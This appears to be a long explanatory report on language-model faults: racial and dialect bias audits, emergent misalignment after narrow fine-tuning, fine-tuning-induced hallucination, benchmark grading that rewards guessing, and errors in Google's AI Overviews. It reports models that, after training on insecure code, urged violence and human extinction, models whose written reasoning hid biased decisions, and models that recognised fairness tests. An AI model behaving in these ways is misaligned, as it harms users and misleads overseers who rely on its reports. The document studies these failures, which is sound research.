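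Their starting point differed from Hofmann's in that Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with the standard dialect. The results for jobs were closer to Hofmann's. When the tweets differed in content, almost every model they tested associated the less prestigious occupations with African American English.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, report that post-training can make hidden bias worse. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta trained further to behave well. When asked outright whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the base model gave a biased answer 49.6% of the time and the trained model 8.1%. When the models instead had to pair "black" and "white" with such words, the base model's pairings were biased 64.1% of the time and the trained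 model's 91.4%. On this second test, 50% would mean no bias.

Internally, the trained model treated the two words more as colours than as races, and Sun and colleagues think this is why its safeguards failed to respond. This explanation also makes the result weaker evidence of racial prejudice, because if the model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may have little to do with people. The rate was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt explicitly identified the words as colours, and it fell to 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced them.

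### Names and dialect in newer models

Researchers have more often tested models with names. In a typical hiring audit, two applications differ only in the candidate's name, one common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each and asked whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human recruiters.

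None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 points, though two of these results were statistically weak. OpenAI's models first favoured white names, then Black names (GPT-4o-mini), and then showed no clear gap (GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026). Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, but they did not test this by comparing models before and after that stage.

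In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the person in a short text. One experiment changed only the name, and the other changed only the dialect. The table shows the resulting differences in how often the models answered yes, in percentage points.

| Question | Black name compared with white name | African American English compared with Standard American English |
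|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

In hiring decisions, all 19 models favoured Black names but penalised the dialect. An audit that varied only the names would have found slight favouritism towards Black applicants and missed the dialect penalty, which was about ten times as large. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily spot, a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", but did not correct the bias against dialect. This explanation fits the results, but Törnberg inferred it without being able to observe the models' training. The dialect result for hiring is also based on only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg composed from a list of dialect features. Developers have since released newer models.

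Dialect bias can also grow when a model compares speakers directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs from the original experiment for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models saw the two versions of each tweet either separately or together. All three rated the African American English version less favourably, and the gap was larger when they saw both together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised gap grew by about 52%. An application that ranks candidates against each other is closer to the side-by-side set-up.

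Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for half the traits and widened it for others when the model rated tweets separately. The effects were just as mixed when it rated them side by side.

Naming a dialect in the prompt can increase a model's bias against its speakers, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that models judged a group more favourably when the prompt named it openly. In Kondapally's side-by-side test, labelling the tweets by dialect widened the gap for two of the three models. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency with seven German dialects in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, matched two writers to choices such as a job as a psychiatrist or as a farmworker.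 All ten showed bias against dialect writers, and the label "dialect" produced more bias than a sample of the dialect did. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful with the names of races but not with the names of dialects.

Over-caution, Gemini's second fault, can also depend on labels. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small open models complete sentences from Wikipedia on race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English instead, they almost never refused, but their completions on sensitive subjects were more negative. The researchers wrote that instruction themselves, and it is rather exaggerated ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so real speakers might get different results.

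### Do laboratory prompts predict real decisions?

Asking a model to sentence a defendant on the basis of one tweet does not reflect how courts make decisions. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls contrived evaluations of this kind "trick tests" and argues that they have little proven connection to harm in actual use. It also found that bias measurements from different realistic uses were largely uncorrelated, so even a realistic test may only be informative about its own task. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, adds that many studies show which groups a model links to which occupations without showing any effect on decisions.

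A benchmark can overstate or understate how toxic or biased a model's output is in a particular use. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.181 for toxicity on a standard set of provocative prompts and 0.000 when it summarised dialogue. Its stereotype score was higher on the summaries (0.089) than on a harmless set of benchmark prompts (0.029).

More realistic hiring prompts have also revealed bias that did not appear with simpler ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with plain résumé tests, in which models told not to discriminate showed hardly any bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%,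 always in favour of Black and female candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the models affected. The models gave neutral grounds for the biased decisions in their written reasoning, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias in open models by editing the models' internal activity. They found the direction in which a model's activity differs between, for example, Black and white candidates, and shifted the activity for every candidate to the midpoint along that direction. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5% in every case. An employer that uses a model through an online service usually cannot edit its internal activity.

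By contrast, a later audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no statistically reliable difference between groups in any of its 36 planned comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The advantage a candidate got from being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured, or larger.

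They also examined whether models behave well because they detect that they are being tested. When candidates differed only in their names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and always ranked the candidates equally. But the models did much the same when candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference. In a disguised version, with candidates of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, and there was still no reliable racial gap.

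These models are newer than those Karvonen and Marks used and may be fairer. However, Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without the company details that had brought the bias back. They also signalled race only through names, so their result does not contradict Törnberg's on dialect. For ranking, they could rule out a penalty as large as earlier research had reported only in hiring.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one, the researchers made a second version that kept the applicant and loan but used the figures for a mostly white area of similar income in the same metropolitan region. Four small open models then decided both versions.

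Three of the four models denied the minority-area version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when given the white area's figures. The same model favoured Black names most strongly in Gao's hiring audit. Mistral 7B, the fourth model, made nearly equal decisions on the two versions, but when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area one, which an applicant would have to address before reapplying.

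Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gap, which grew under some prompts. However, the prompts stated the area's minority percentage, which a careful lender would leave out, and gave no credit history. The result is a reason for caution about small models given such data, but it does not show how a bank's system behaves.

Stating a home buyer's race is enough to change the housing advice that models give. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), of the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, asked seven models to recommend zip codes in four cities. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or left race out. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* reports that for every group and city, at least one model steered buyers towards areas where their own group was more numerous. US law forbids estate agents to do this. Models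 steered white buyers most consistently, while the direction for Hispanic buyers varied by city and model. Adding a preference, such as a short commute or a safe neighbourhood, usually increased the number of models that steered.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Few people tell a chatbot their race when they look for a home, although a chatbot with memory may already have that information. New York City's business assistant, a chatbot in public use, has also given discriminatory housing advice.

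None of these audits followed real applicants through a deployed language model. That would require an employer's or lender's records of who applied and who was accepted. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used data of this kind from pymetrics, a company whose algorithm recommends candidates to many employers, and compared selection rates by race for each position. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to large employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling did not decide whether the discrimination took place.

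## Fine-tuning that changes unrelated answers or teaches guessing

Fine-tuning can leave old biases in place, as the dialect experiments suggest, and it can also damage answers unrelated to the training examples. A model that learned to write insecure code also recommended violence, and models that learned new facts started getting old ones wrong. Developers may also score answers in a way that teaches models to guess.

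Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tune a model and test whether its answers get worse. None of these experiments traces a released product's bad answers to flaws in its fine-tuning. The nearest confirmed case is ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which spread from one personality to the rest of the product.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the answer contained code with security flaws that the request had not asked for. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that when the researchers asked about other subjects, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

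This effect is called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers or users would not want, and here the bad behaviour emerged on subjects the fine-tuning had not covered.

Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish.

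As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code, but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code did not cause it either. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the result. The examples differed in what the user wanted. Giving vulnerable code to a teacher who asks for it is helpful, but giving it to someone who expects a working program is careless or malicious.

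The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers have since produced it with wrong advice on medicine, finance and car maintenance, and even with examples that look harmless individually, such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

Language models wrote many of these training sets, so the harm might come from something peculiar to machine-written text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning models on answers people had posted on a chemistry forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Perhaps any further training on a narrow subject undoes some of a model's earlier safety training.

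In other experiments, bad examples still do much more damage than harmless ones. Nadaf trained a model on a mixture of bad material from four subjects, and it gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% after training on a harmless mixture of the same size and variety.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to fine-tune a model on narrow data without making it misaligned on unrelated questions. In most cases, the better a model had learned its training examples, the more misaligned it became on other questions. They varied the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice, but no schedule made the model noticeably safer without also making it learn the advice less well.

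### A reckless speaker inside the model

Fine-tuning on code can change a model's answers about boredom or money. One explanation is that the model learns what kind of person would give the answers in the training data. In pre-training, it learned to continue text by many kinds of people, and someone who gives reckless answers on one subject probably gives them on others. A competing explanation is that some of the weights that change for the narrow task also affect unrelated answers.

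Nadaf tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, by looking for signs of such a speaker before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model writes a response under a neutral system prompt.
2. It then reads that response twice, once under a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once under a prompt that describes a careful one.
3. The words are identical, so the difference in the model's internal activity reflects who it was told is speaking.
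4. Many such differences together give a small set of directions in the model's internal activity.

Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sport. The directions overlapped by 0.513, where identical sets would score 1 and random ones less than 0.001. The model therefore had a fairly general internal pattern for a reckless speaker before anyone trained it to be reckless.

In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice and removed these directions from its internal activity throughout training. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf then added the directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training. The rate rose as the directions were added more strongly, up to 45.4%, while adding a random direction had no effect.

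This is good evidence that the directions matter, but the removal was not precise, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf may have prevented it from playing any bad character, rather than just from generalising a narrow lesson. All the measurements come from a single model.

When Nadaf fine-tuned this model on the insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The original control, which framed the same code as teaching material, gave between 4.5% and 8.0%, the opposite of the pattern Betley and colleagues found. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a finer measurement of how far the first training step moved the model towards misaligned answers. The effect of the teaching framing may therefore depend on the model.

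Repairing a model that is already misaligned is harder. Removing the directions from such a model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit its weights failed. In an experiment Nadaf cites, Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model away from the bad persona during training instead of removing the direction, and its misalignment rose from 24% to 51%.

Some apparent fixes for misalignment caused by fine-tuning only hide it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising. After these remedies, the models passed general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled their training data. A firm that fine-tuned a model on flawed code could miss this misalignment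 if it tested the model only with questions about other subjects.

### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

A single misalignment rate also does not show which kinds of bad answer have become more common. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to measure eight behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 items. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it.

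Several of the eight behaviours match the faulty outputs defined earlier:

- Discrimination is a discriminatory output. The test describes an ambiguous situation and invites a stereotyped guess. In an invented example, a rich man and a poor man leave a shop, and the question is which of them stole something. The right answer is that nobody can tell.
- Sycophancy is a biased output. The test includes users who assert a wrong answer or mention their politics.
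- Abusive content is often discriminatory, since many of the prompts ask for hateful remarks about a group.
- Hallucination covers false answers, including common misconceptions that the model repeats as fact.

The others are deception, hostility to humanity, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The deception test also produces false statements because it pressures the model to deny a fact it was just told is true.

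Domingues and colleagues express each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, a rise in discriminatory answers from 20% to 40% is a shift of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every scored answer is now bad. The table gives the average shift over the thirteen datasets for six of the models.

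| Model | All eight behaviours | Discrimination | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.698 | 0.438 | 0.730 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.333 | 0.127 | 0.406 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.223 | 0.320 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.271 | 0.583 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

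Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B shifted by similar amounts overall, but Qwen3 8B became clearly more sycophantic while Gemma 3 4B hardly did. The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least. For Qwen3.8, this may be because its architecture is unusual and the fine-tuning method altered a smaller part of it than of the other models. The deception figures need careful interpretation because the original models already failed 46% to 70% of the time, which left less room for them to get worse.

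The eight questions from the original experiment missed some of these changes. On average, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions, yet their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. A developer who relied on the questions would have concluded that the training was harmless. However, part of the shift could come from training on code in general, since the insecure code dataset is the only one of the thirteen without a closely matched harmless version.

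Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of altered models that had identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Deception was usually the behaviour that differed most, followed by discrimination. The rate on the eight questions is still useful for judging how much a model has changed overall, because the two measures have a correlation of 0.84.

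Some of the shift may reflect lost ability rather than a new tendency. Ministral 3, which changed most, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and a model that misreads more questions could give more stereotyped answers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and language models judged the answers. But the harmless versions of the datasets produced almost no shift, so fine-tuning by itself is unlikely to explain the results.

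### Teaching a model facts it did not know

Fine-tuning can also cause hallucinations even when every training example is true. Many firms want a model to know their products, staff or rules, and may try to teach it by fine-tuning on questions and answers. Some researchers suspected that this would teach the model to guess, because it would be practising answers it had no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now several generations old. They first checked which facts the model could already recall by asking each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. For example, when asked where Benedict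 is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test fell. A simple equation fitted the results well:

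$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned to answer. Suppose half the training set is known and half unknown. Once the model has learned the known half, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. If training continues until the model has also learned the unknown half, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

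Fine-tuning on unknown facts also made the model less reliable on questions it used to answer well. After 50 passes through a training set made up only of unknown facts, it correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions that it had originally got right with every set of examples, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping after five to ten passes avoided most of the harm, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. Filtering those facts out beforehand also worked, but neither precaution helps a firm that wants to teach the model something new.

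*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that later studies found the same effect in long answers and in single claims within ordinary training examples. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in newer open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They fine-tuned the models on a mix of 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. The smallest model's accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Its accuracy did not fall like this when they left out the unknown facts.

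Kaplan and colleagues also tested three possible causes. The model might have learned a general habit of answering whether or not it knows, it might have run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones about similar things. They taught the model facts about invented places that had either realistic names or random codes for names. After it learned that a city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

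This suggests that similar names interfere with each other. Consistent with this, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more likely even in contexts where they are irrelevant. A firm's product and place names look much more like Bergadena than like random codes, so fine-tuning on the firm's own data would probably cause the kind of harm that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

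To reduce forgetting while still letting the model learn, they penalised it during fine-tuning for moving its answer probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The loss on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, a developer can instead update only its attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. A model trained this way learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot little.

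Most fine-tuning data is less extreme than a list of 8,000 unfamiliar facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run but only 2.6 points below where it had started. An operator can also avoid the problem by supplying facts through retrieval instead of fine-tuning, although the answers then depend on the retrieved documents.

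### Why guessing pays

Some false answers begin in pre-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that gives one has either memorised it or guessed. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors.

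A base model could in principle learn in later training to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by the way they grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, which is right about once in 365 times, scores better on average. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong.

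Their proposal is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence level $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points and does better to admit that it does not know. At exactly 75%, the two choices are worth the same.

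OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the research, illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns of figures are OpenAI's percentages. The last two apply the proposed penalties to those percentages and are in points per 100 questions.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
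|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. Neither model was told of a penalty before answering, though. With a large enough penalty, a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0, so a developer still has to check that a model answers enough questions to be useful.

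The comparison between these two released OpenAI models does not establish that grading caused o4-mini's errors, because the models differ in many ways. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but claims that scoreboards based on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. The calculation shows which answer earns the most points. How much this scoring affects a real model depends on how closely its developer relies on those scores when choosing data and training methods.

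The link is more direct if a developer uses the same right-or-wrong score as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when "I don't know" also earns a reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So changing the reward can change how often a model guesses, at least for the models and datasets tested.

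Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* examines whether accuracy scores also discourage developers from using known remedies. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and a model gave no final answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but also right ones, because some of the discarded answers were correct. A developer who compared the accuracy of a model with and without this check would reject the version that made fewer errors.

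A model with a search engine has to guess at fewer questions. But according to the 2025 paper, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds no clear answer.

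## Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results, are the most widely seen application that combines a language model with search. Google released them to everyone in the US in May 2024, and by July 2025 it reported that more than 2 billion people worldwide were seeing them.

### From a search to a summary

Google's May 2024 post *AI Overviews* explains how the feature works. When someone types a query, Google's ranking systems find relevant pages. A customised Gemini language model writes a short answer from them, and Google shows it with links to pages that should support it.

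Google shows an AI Overview only when it expects the overview to add something to the usual results and is highly confident in the quality of the answer, but it does not publish its criteria. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A typical overview had eight links. On average, about 30% of the websites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

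### Glue on pizza and a daily helping of rocks

Soon after the launch, people shared screenshots of overviews that advised eating rocks and putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. Google confirmed that those two answers were real but said that many other screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant.

The answer about eating rocks was a response to the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked Google this before, and few web pages discuss it seriously. Google calls this a data void, meaning a subject with little good material. However, a supplier of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The search found that page, and the model summarised it as if it were serious. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) attributed such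 answers to articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and to jokes on Reddit.

The glue advice came from a discussion forum. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the odd advice came from spoof comments written about ten years earlier. Google said that in a small number of other cases, the model had misinterpreted the language on a page.

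Google said that overviews generally do not "hallucinate" the way other language model products might, because it builds them to show only information that top search results support. This safeguard did not prevent the wrong answer about rocks, because a web page supported it.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes and described some of them:

- It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, which should not get an overview, and limited the use of satire and humour.
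- It limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content where they could lead to misleading advice.
- It stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had not proved helpful.
- It added restrictions for health queries. It already aimed to show no overviews for hard news.

Most of these repairs change which pages the model receives or whether it answers. Google also mentioned, but did not describe, improvements to its algorithms for misread pages.

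Google still appeared to limit user-generated content in its overviews in 2026. Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of the links in overviews led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. Despite its restrictions on health queries, Google showed an overview for 26.6% of the 278 health queries in the sample, about twice the overall rate.

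### Bad pages, misread pages and claims from nowhere

An AI Overview can be wrong because it draws on a page that is a joke, contains a mistake or was planted to mislead search assistants. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes a search for the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to three pages from which a reader could not have determined the year: a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

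In other cases the page is accurate but the model misreads it. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a search for the name of a river to the west of Goldsboro, a city in North Carolina. The correct answer was the Little River, but Google answered the Neuse River, even though it had found a tourism website with the right information. Xu and colleagues found an overview that described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its sources the mission would fly around the Moon without entering lunar orbit.

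The model can also add a claim that none of the linked pages contains. In another of Xu's examples, Google answered that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket site. The linked pages named other sellers but did not mention AXS. The claim may still be true, since the model could have learned it in training or from a page that Google did not link.

Each of these faults needs a different fix. Google can filter out joke pages, but that won't stop the model from misreading a reliable page. Even when the model reads its sources correctly, it can still add claims they don't contain. To catch those, Google would have to compare the finished answer with its sources.

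Outsiders cannot always tell which fault caused a wrong answer. In late 2025 a Toronto data analyst, Stephen Punwasi, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. The model may have received that article and not used it, or it may never have received it, and only Google could check which.

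### Correct answers and supported answers

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and supported if the linked pages back it up. The advice to eat rocks was supported but wrong, and the Coachella answer may have been correct even though the linked pages didn't back it up.

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to measure whether AI Overviews were accurate and whether their linked sources supported them. Oumi searched Google for each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and saved the overviews and the passages they linked to. GPT-5 then compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the passages supported every claim. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3.

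| Result | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported, calculated from the rows above | 54% | 40% |

Oumi's own figure for the last entry is 39%. Google's answers became more accurate, but the share that a reader could fully verify from the links fell by about a quarter.

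These two results are compatible because they cover different parts of the text. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it got the requested fact right, whatever else it contained, but as fully supported only if every claim in it had support. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for former baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. That overview would pass the accuracy test if the question had been about his age, but fail if it had been about the date.

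Longer answers are therefore less likely to be fully supported, even if each claim is just as likely to be supported. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an overview with four claims is fully supported 81% of the time, and one with twelve claims 54% of the time. If Gemini 3 gives more background than Gemini 2 did, this alone could lower the score, but Oumi did not report the length of the overviews.

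A newer model may also know more, so it can give the right answer from its training and link to a page that covers the subject but lacks the particular fact. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, so it is often right without consulting a page. Another possibility, suggested by Oumi, is that models trained to reason at length hallucinate more. Nobody outside Google can easily test these explanations, because Google does not disclose what text the model receives.

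### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the analysis had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions do not reflect what people search for.

The first objection has limited force. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own checked set of about a quarter of the questions. According to Oumi, Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two sets. That difference could shift the 91% figure a little, but it would not explain why accuracy rose between two rounds that used the same questions. It also has little to do with whether the links support the answers.

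The second objection is stronger. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than most, and the 9% error rate is probably too high an estimate for everyday searches. But each SimpleQA question has one fixed answer, while people also ask Google for advice and about breaking news, and Google could do worse on some of those searches.

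The support figures have a weakness that Google's objections do not address. Most links in an overview lead to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the claims with that passage rather than with the whole page. It therefore counted a claim as unsupported even if the supporting fact appeared two paragraphs further down. Oumi also excluded overviews with any other kind of link. People checked the automatic judges by hand on only a small sample, which for HallOumi included 25 accurate overviews.

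The test also did not compare AI Overviews with ordinary search results. Someone who reads those results can get the wrong year for the Bob Marley Museum too.

### How many errors an hour?

*The New York Times* reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate comes from multiplying an error rate of about one in ten by more than 5 trillion searches a year. TechSpot put the figure at more than 57 million an hour, which assumes that an overview appears on every search. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that overviews appear on half of all searches and have an error rate of 9%, and got about 616 million wrong answers a day, or 26 million an hour.

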